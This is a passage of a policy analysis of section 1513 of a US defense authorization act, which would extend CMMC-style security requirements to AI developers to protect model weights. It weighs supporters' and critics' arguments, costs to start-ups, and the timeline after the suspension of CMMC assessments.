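Separately, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. It is unconfirmed whether the accord's text covers the security of model weights.

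### Supporters and doubters

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, says the section closes a dangerous gap in the protection of military AI. Its main economic argument is that purchasing rules give vendors a reason to build in security from the start. That is plausible for companies that strongly want defense work, but less so for a developer that earns nearly all its money elsewhere and could turn down defense contracts.

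Lawyers at Crowell & Moring suggest in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that the department buys so much that its requirements could become informal standards for the whole AI industry. This would help protect model weights, because securing one copy of a model to a military standard does little good if identical copies are left exposed.

Public criticism of section 1513 is hard to find. The worry about burdens on new suppliers comes mainly from disputes over other rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), for example, objected to limits on share buybacks, warning that "punitive strings" would discourage commercial companies from defense work. The Pentagon used a similar argument when it suspended outside CMMC assessments.

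The argument is stronger here than against the price of a CMMC assessment. Protection similar to that of a national security system could require new buildings, vetted staff and separate hardware. OpenAI or Google could pay for that, but a start-up with one good model might not be able to. The requirement to match security to risk should spare most small suppliers this expense, because the top level is for systems that capable attackers particularly want. A small company that trains a leading model would still face the full cost, but that seems fair because its weights would be as valuable to a thief as a large company's.

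### Building on a suspended programme

Congress based the framework partly on CMMC when CMMC's rollout had only just begun. The Senate committee's July 2025 bill had already combined the AI framework with a report on how small businesses were coping with CMMC (Friedman, 2025, *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*). Seven months after the act became law, the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments.

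Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, written before the suspension, predicted that the department was unlikely to abandon CMMC and would extend it to AI, including for suppliers new to defense work. The first prediction still looks reasonable, because self-assessments and affirmations remain in force. Extending CMMC to AI now looks harder, because developers would mostly assess themselves against any requirements for weights added today, and self-assessment has a poor record even for familiar controls.

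CMMC leaves out a training cluster with no FCI or CUI, so even after a restart the department would have to add a new asset category for weights, decide which requirements apply to it and find assessors who understand accelerator clusters. Adding the category is mainly legal drafting, but the shortage of assessors took years to develop and will not disappear quickly.

The other problem is how long the framework could take. Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC also began with an instruction in a defense authorization act and took years to finish. The fiscal year 2020 act became law in December 2019, and the contract rule took effect in November 2025. At the same pace, an AI framework would first bind a developer in late 2031.

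The department can work around this because Congress requires it to extend CMMC only "to the maximum extent feasible" and lets it act by means other than a DFARS amendment. It could start with the few developers whose models it uses most, put a short list of requirements for weights into their agreements, and send government assessors to check compliance. The government-led assessments that the department kept in July would suit such a small group.
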